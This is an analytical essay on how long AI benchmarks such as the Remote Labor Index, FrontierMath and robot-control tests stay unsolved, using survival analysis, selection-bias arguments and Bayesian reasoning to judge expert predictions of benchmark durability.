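The Remote Labor Index, introduced by Mazeika and colleagues in October 2025, gives AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to do. It measures how often the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% at launch. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

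That is far from 100%, but a second professional who was exactly as skilled as the first and redid every project would also fall short, because reviewers would sometimes prefer the original. If reviewers never called a tie, the second professional would score about 50%. The best agent may therefore be closer to an ordinary freelancer than its score suggests, unless clients had already weeded out the weaker freelancers.

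The same score also counts against some optimistic forecasts. *2025 in AI predictions* lists forecasts for 2026, including one by Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI, who thought AI would probably do any job on a computer screen better, faster and more cheaply than people by then. With a month of the year left, an agent that falls short on more than half of freelance projects is strong evidence against his forecast. A sceptic who had relied on the earlier score of 2.5% would also have been badly wrong, because the odds of success rose from about 0.026 to 0.70, or 27-fold, in about a year. Another rise of that size would take the score to 95%, but two scores are too few to establish a trend.

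### What the hard tests have in common

The lack of a quick check of correctness is a plausible explanation for why these tests are hard, but it doesn't fit every result. Training works best when a computer can mark millions of attempts, which isn't possible for research judgement or freelance work. But olympiad proofs in ordinary prose also needed human graders, and models went from under 5% in March 2025 to a gold medal in July. The Remote Labor Index also depends on human judgement, and its best score rose more than that of any other test here. FrontierMath Erdős has a very reliable automatic check, yet scores on it started at 3%.

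Long tasks give models more chances to make a mistake that ruins everything after it. This probably explains part of the low launch score on the Remote Labor Index, but length did not keep Bartosz Naskręcki's FrontierMath problem from being solved, even though he thought a mathematician would need at least a month to find an approach. TASTE is the strongest example of a short task that is hard for models. Each task is a single choice between two documents, and models do worse on it, relative to people, than on many tasks that take days.

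Perception and physical action are harder to assess, because none of the four tests requires a body. Seeing and acting on a screen is no longer much of an obstacle. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, OpenAI reports 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra at about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% at about 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also scored close to the maximum on the ARC-AGI-3 games with the provider adapter. Robot benchmarks are needed to show whether physical action is more of an obstacle.

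AI has solved even problems with no known answer, which a model can't have memorised. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems at once. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% of these were full solutions and another 27% settled special cases. Only 78 of the 372 results were counterexamples, which is also evidence against Romik's forecast. Each result took on average about three hours of ordinary computing, at a very rough cost of $100 to $1,000.

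The same release shows that open problems are still hard. OpenAI posed about 4,000 of them to its model, which got results on 9% and fully solved about 6%. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) describes leading AI systems as superhuman at solving open problems. That is compatible with such low success rates because the human score on a set of open problems is zero by construction. A score of 3% on FrontierMath Erdős is therefore above the human score, while 3% on an exam that people pass is far below it.

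None of the four suggestions distinguishes the tests that are still hard from those that models have since beaten. A more mundane explanation fits at least the two mathematics benchmarks: their makers chose problems that both people and the AI systems of the day had already failed to solve. Bloom picked his 68 after people had spent more than a year trying models on the whole list, by which time most of the problems that were easy for AI had been solved. As with FrontierMath's Tier 4, choosing problems this way guarantees a low score at launch but doesn't prevent the next model from scoring higher.

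| Test | Opened | Best result at launch | Latest result | Age in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Erdős | September 2026 | 2 of 68 | 17 of 68 solved by anyone | 3 months |
| TASTE | August 2026 | 60% | Newer models near or below chance | About 4 months |
| FrontierMath: Open Problems | January 2026 (pilot) | 0 of 14 | Several solved, most with human help | 10 months |
| Remote Labor Index | October 2025 | 2.5% | 41.3% | 13 months |

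FrontierMath Erdős, TASTE and the 50-problem version of Open Problems, which dates only from July, are too new to count as having lasted. The Remote Labor Index has lasted a year, but scores on it have already risen much of the way to the maximum. None of the four has lasted nearly as long as ARC-AGI-1, which went unsolved for five years. Humanity's Last Exam is older than all four and has remained unsolved since early 2025.

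## How much weight the next such prediction deserves

To judge an expert's prediction that a new benchmark will last for years, it is best to start with how long earlier benchmarks lasted. Several studies are relevant, but they use different samples and definitions of saturation, and one of the largest does not measure benchmark lifetimes.

### Measured lifetimes

The 60 language benchmarks that Akhtar and colleagues studied were between one month and nine and a half years old. Benchmarks found through AI companies' reports had to appear in at least five of them, so the sample is mostly well-known tests. Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. Age and the number of questions were the most consistent predictors of saturation in the study's statistical model, but the raw difference between old and new benchmarks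 is small enough that it could be due to chance. Keeping the test set private made no clear difference to saturation.

These percentages can't be used to calculate how long benchmarks last, because the study's saturation index can fall again as soon as a stronger model pulls ahead of the rest. If saturation were permanent and 43% of benchmarks had reached it at an average age of about a year, roughly 90% or more would be saturated after five years.

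A fixed threshold avoids this problem, because the best score so far never goes down. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (Deveci and Ataman, 2025) covers 52 benchmarks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had used to evaluate their own models, and counts a benchmark as solved once any of those models scored at least 80%. By August 2025, models had solved 27 of them.

| Year of release | Benchmarks | Still below 80% |
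|---|---|---|
| 2023 or earlier | 18 | 2 |
| 2024 | 16 | 8 |
| 2025 | 18 | 15 |

Deveci and Ataman found that 10 of the 34 benchmarks in their sample released before 2025 were still unsolved, although they write that models had surpassed nearly all benchmarks from before that year. The sample leaves out any test that the three companies chose not to report. If the companies avoided tests on which their models did badly, benchmarks in general last longer than these figures suggest.

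In *How Much Has Embodied AI Progressed?*, Yang, Goh and colleagues (2026) combined 395,092 trials of 44 robot-control programs on four benchmarks in which simulated robot arms handle objects. They call a benchmark saturated when they expect the best program to succeed at least half the time on 90% of its tasks. Two of the benchmarks have an easier and a harder part, or use two kinds of robot, so the study gives six lifetimes:

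| Benchmark | Months from release to saturation |
|---|---|
| LIBERO | At most 12 |
| SimplerEnv, Google robot | 7 |
| SimplerEnv, WidowX robot | 21 |
| RoboTwin 2.0, clean scenes | 0 |
| RoboTwin 2.0, randomised scenes | 16 |
| RoboDojo | More than 4, not yet saturated |

Yang and colleagues summarise these results as 7 to 21 months for tests that were hard at release. That range excludes the clean scenes of RoboTwin 2.0, which an existing program could already handle when they came out. Excluding them makes sense when a new test's first scores are known to be low, but less sense when the test is still being built. In *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, an Epoch AI podcast episode, the engineer Tom Adamczewski describes MirrorCode, a benchmark in which a model has to rebuild a program without seeing its source code. He meant it to be very hard, but models had saturated many of the early tasks before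 it was released.

The podcast's host estimates that most benchmarks now last for months and very good ones for a year or two. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions from late 2023, was one of the better ones. Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch AI's benchmarking team, thinks models only really saturated it two years later, well after reasoning models had arrived. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022) described rapid saturation in language benchmarks even before ChatGPT existed.

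### Why unsolved benchmarks are mostly new

Of the 25 benchmarks that Deveci and Ataman found unsolved, 15 had come out in the previous eight months. The same pattern would appear if every test had an equal chance of being solved each month, because older tests would have had more months in which to be solved. Companies had also adopted many new tests in 2025, which adds to the number of recent ones, so the pattern doesn't show that designers had learned to make tests that last.

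Unsolved tests also make it hard to calculate an average lifetime. Leaving them out makes benchmarks look too short-lived, because the tests that last longest are the most likely to be missing. Treating their current age as their full lifetime has the same effect. Medical researchers face this problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, and they handle it with survival analysis. Applied to benchmarks, this method counts an unsolved test as having lasted at least its current age, without guessing when it will be solved.

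The simplest version assumes that the chance of being solved is the same every month. The monthly rate is then the number of tests solved, divided by the total months that all the tests spent unsolved. For the five robot tests that were hard at release, this is

4 / (12 + 7 + 21 + 16 + 4) = 1/15.

A rate of one in 15 per month gives a median lifetime of 15 × ln 2, or about 10.4 months. Treating RoboDojo's first four months as its whole lifetime would lower the median to 8.3 months.

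Deveci and Ataman's table shows only whether a model had passed each test by August 2025, not when. That is still enough for a rough estimate. With a constant rate and a median lifetime of m months, the share of tests still unsolved at age t is

S(t) = 2^(−t/m).

If companies released tests evenly through the year, the 2024 tests were about 14 months old on average. Half were unsolved, so m, the median time until a test is solved, is about 14 months. The 2025 tests were about four months old on average, and 15 of 18 were unsolved, so m is about 15 months. With a median of 15 months, two or three of the 18 older tests should still have been unsolved, and two were.

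The agreement is encouraging, but the samples are small. If five of the 16 tests from 2024 had been unsolved instead of eight, that year's estimate would have been about eight months. If 11 had been unsolved, it would have been about 26 months.

### How cases get into the record

Lists of failed predictions exaggerate how often experts are wrong, because people enjoy repeating confident predictions that turned out to be wrong. Suppose half of all predictions that a benchmark will stay unsolved are wrong, and writers quote the wrong ones four times as often as the right ones. Then four-fifths of the quoted predictions will be wrong.

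Timing adds to this bias. One good model can refute a ten-year prediction within months, but nobody can confirm it for ten years. All the ten-year predictions made in 2024 have therefore failed or remain open, and counting only the settled ones would give a failure rate of 100%. A fair count would include every claim made when each benchmark came out and treat the open ones like unsolved tests. Forecasting panels come closest because they record everyone's answer in advance. Their members also underestimated progress in mathematics, so selective quotation can't be the whole explanation.

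Many benchmark makers keep only the questions that current models get wrong, which makes a new test look further from being solved than it is. Suppose a model always solves 40 of 100 candidate questions, solves another 40 half the time, and never solves the last 20. The makers run it once and keep the 40 questions it gets wrong, so its recorded score is zero. About 20 of those are questions it solves half the time, so if they ran it again, it would get about ten of the 40 right, or 25%. A slightly better model that reliably solved those 20 would score 50%, even if it couldn't solve any of the questions the old model never solved.

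Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, shows how this penalises the models that benchmark makers use to filter questions. Suppose four models try each question, and the makers keep it only if fewer than two get it right. When exactly one of the first three succeeds, the makers keep the question only if the fourth fails. Li proves that a model can therefore never score higher on the remaining questions than it would have if an outside model had taken its place in the filtering. On BigCodeBench, a programming benchmark, the penalty persisted when the models answered in another prompt format. A later model that took no part in the filtering avoids this penalty, so some of its lead over the older models comes from how the test was made.

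Filtering also makes a test harder, which can keep it unsolved for longer. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) reports that filtering against one model generally lowered scores for all models, and that a stronger filtering model left harder questions. But filtering also left too many questions on which human annotators disagreed. Some of those may have no clear right answer, and a test full of them could stay "unsolved" forever. *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021) adds that filtering can leave a test with no questions on some skills the task requires, because the filtering model already has those skills.

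Wrong answer keys have a similar effect, and FrontierMath was not the only benchmark with many of them. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), physicists checked the questions and grading of several leading benchmarks. On one benchmark, GPT-5.6 had a reported score of 32.29% on the full set, but it scored over 87% on the questions the physicists kept. Removing questions could have made the test easier, so the two scores aren't directly comparable. But the physicists often found that the model was right and the answer key was wrong, so they weren't just removing questions the model had answered incorrectly.

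Mistakes like these make durability claims look better than they should, while selective quotation makes them look worse. Question filtering mostly makes a claim seem reasonable when the first scores come out and foolish a year later.

Fame could also bias the record. Companies that want to announce a high score put more effort into well-known benchmarks, so these should be solved sooner and make benchmarks in general look less durable than they are. Akhtar and colleagues found little evidence of this effect. Once they allowed for age, neither citations nor appearances in company reports were significantly related to saturation. But nearly all their benchmarks were well known, so the study can't show how much longer an obscure test would have lasted. Benchmarks can also become famous because they last. ARC-AGI-1 became famous partly because it went unsolved for five years, and people soon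 forget a test that models solve within a month.

### What an expert's word adds

A made-up example shows how to combine a base rate with an expert's opinion. Suppose benchmarks have a median lifetime of 18 months and a constant rate of being solved. Three years is two medians, so a new test has a 25% chance of lasting that long. Now suppose experts call a test durable in 90% of the cases where it does last three years, and in 70% of the cases where it doesn't. After an expert has called it durable, the chance that it will last is

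(0.25 × 0.9) / (0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.7) = 0.30.

In this example, an expert's prediction that a test will stay unsolved raises the chance that it does by only five points, from 25% to 30%, because experts predict this about most tests. It is more informative when an expert declines to make that prediction, which lowers the chance from 25% to 10%.

Measured lifetimes can replace the invented 18 months. The last column below still uses the invented 90% and 70%.

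| Base rate | Median lifetime | Chance of lasting three years | After an expert calls it durable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 18 months | 25% | 30% |
| Deveci and Ataman, 80% threshold | About 15 months | 19% | 23% |
| Yang and colleagues, robot tests hard at release | About 10 months | 9% | 11% |

Nobody has measured how often experts call a test durable when it lasts and when it doesn't, but we can calculate how good their judgement would need to be. For their predictions to raise a test's chance of lasting from 19% to 50%, they would have to call lasting tests durable about 4.3 times as often as they call other tests durable. For the robot tests, the ratio would have to be about ten. An expert with a documented record that good would deserve to be believed, but none of the people who made the famous predictions had one.

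The assumption that tests are solved at a constant rate is also doubtful. If AI progress speeds up, the rate rises and fewer tests last three years. If some tests are much harder than others, the rate falls with age, because the easy ones are solved first. Suppose half of all tests have a median lifetime of six months and the other half 36 months. A new test then has a 52% chance of lasting a year. One that has already lasted three years has a 78% chance of lasting another, since it is almost certainly one of the hard ones. So a long record of surviving new models deserves more weight than an expert's opinion on launch day. It doesn't guarantee that a test will last, though. ARC-AGI-1 had such a record until o3 scored 87.5% on it.

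### Asking for a better prediction

A prediction is much easier to use if it comes with a date, a probability and a pass mark. Yang and colleagues, for example, expect RoboDojo to reach their definition of saturation in September 2027, with a 95% interval from April 2027 to January 2028, if the recent pace of progress continues. This forecast may already look cautious, since the best program in the study's calculation scored 42%, and in November 2026 Anthropic reported a score of 65% for Claude Fable 5.2.

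Precision doesn't make a forecast accurate, however. Paul Christiano gave a probability and a date for AI winning the olympiad gold medal, and his forecast was poor. Ed Hovy's remark about the Winograd challenge was right, though it gave no date. A vague warning can still contain a good argument, so readers shouldn't dismiss it just because it lacks a number.

Forecasters should start from base rates and recent trends before considering how hard the questions look. Those in the 2022 tournament failed to beat a simple trend rule. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) fits straight lines and S-shaped curves to the best scores on major benchmarks. Early scores can mislead because S-shaped curves are nearly flat at first, so a score may rise only from 1% to 3% while models are improving quickly. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which estimates benchmark difficulty and model ability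 on one scale, warns that it probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest tests for this reason.

Trends can also change suddenly. Yang and colleagues use the Elo scale from chess, on which a program rated 400 points above a task has odds of ten to one of succeeding. On a test whose tasks are all equally hard, going from a score of p to a score of q requires a gain of

400 × log₁₀[ q(1 − p) / (p(1 − q)) ] points.

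Going from 10% to 90% therefore takes 763 points. The best robot program improved by about 70 points a year until June 2026 and by about 730 a year afterwards. The climb would have taken 11 years at the old pace and would take about one at the new pace. Raw scores sped up too. The best score on RoboTwin's randomised scenes stayed at 46% for more than a year, then rose to 76% between August and October 2026. A forecaster who looked only at those scores in July would have had no reason to expect the jump.

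The same formula can help in designing a test that lasts. El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, recommend that leading models score between 0.1% and 10% at launch. They also pass on advice from Ofir Press, who created the software benchmark SWE-bench, to write questions so hard that models three times as good would still score zero. Starting at 0.1% instead of 10% adds 818 points to the gap. At the old pace of robot progress, that would have made a test last nearly 12 years longer, but at the new pace it would add only 13 months. Even with launch scores below 1%, ARC-AGI-3 lasted only about five months if the provider adapter counts.

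Forecasters should also say what they mean by "last". *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026) tests knowledge about Taiwan, with questions chosen so that current models would score between 46.9% and 74.6%. Seven weeks after the questions were fixed, 22 of 108 models scored above that range, and the best reached 91.6%. The test was no longer hard for the best models, but scores were still spread over 91 points, so it could separate most of the others. A prediction that it would stay hard could have failed while a prediction that it would stay useful came true.

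A claim about what AI can't do should specify which methods it doesn't cover, as Merrill and Sabharwal's did. But the more methods it leaves out, the less it helps predict how long the benchmark will last. Mike Knoop's forecast about ARC, for example, covered only a contest with tight limits on computing power. Two forecasts would have been more useful, one for the restricted contest and one for any system.

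A low score is good evidence that a task is hard for current models, but not that it is beyond AI. The most common mistake is to infer the second from the first. Deveci and Ataman, for instance, listed FrontierMath among the unsolved tests in 2025, and less than a year later a model scored 87% on its first three tiers. Some tasks are impossible, such as the River Crossing puzzles that had no solution, but showing this takes a proof about the task. Proofs about a type of model are also useful, as long as developers keep using that type in the way the proof assumes. Repeated failures by one model are much weaker evidence, as the Erdős problems showed.

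Confusing the two is especially risky when people use an unsolved test as evidence of safety. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026) describes how low scores on hard tests once let researchers show that AI could not yet do certain things. METR's collection of long software tasks was one of these tests, but by early 2026 the leading models could reliably do all but about a dozen of the tasks. A company that relies on such a test should have a replacement ready well before it expects to need one, because even if the median lifetime is 15 months, about 43% of tests will be solved within a year.

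### What experts still judge well

Experts have been much better at explaining what a score means than at predicting when models will reach it. Hofstadter's warning about the Winograd challenge and Chollet's warning about what solving ARC would prove both depended on knowing what the questions required, which a trend line can't show.

Burnham likewise thinks a high score on GPQA shows that a model can answer self-contained science questions at graduate level, and that people should be careful about concluding more. He urges the same caution about GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark of office work whose name suggests a link with economic output. Its tasks come with all the documents they need, unlike most real jobs, so a high score shows that people can hand such tasks to AI but doesn't show that AI can replace the workers.

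Specialists are also needed to check low scores. The fault could easily be in either the model's answer or the answer key, and only someone who knows the physics can tell which. Esposito and Zhang (2026) argue in *The Benchmark Ceiling* that this kind of judgement becomes more valuable as AI improves. In their model, a question is most informative when its difficulty is close to the ability of the best models. It provides little information if they all get it right or all get it wrong. As models improve, the informative questions become harder, and fewer people can write them.

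Their conclusion about rising costs is less secure, because they assume in their model that harder questions become steeply more expensive to write. Some of their evidence also comes from micro1, a company that supplies expert workers. Adamczewski guesses that AI already doubles the speed of his own benchmark work, which could offset some of the cost, though he admits that people are bad at estimating such speedups.

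Experts can also misread a benchmark. Adamczewski says that in 2020 he would have expected a model that could answer half of GPQA's questions to have far larger economic effects than it did. He misjudged what the score would mean for the wider economy, which is very different from what a science quiz tests. The physicists who checked answer keys and the mathematicians who reviewed FrontierMath's errors had a narrower job. They could examine each question and solution, and they didn't have to guess what the next model would do.
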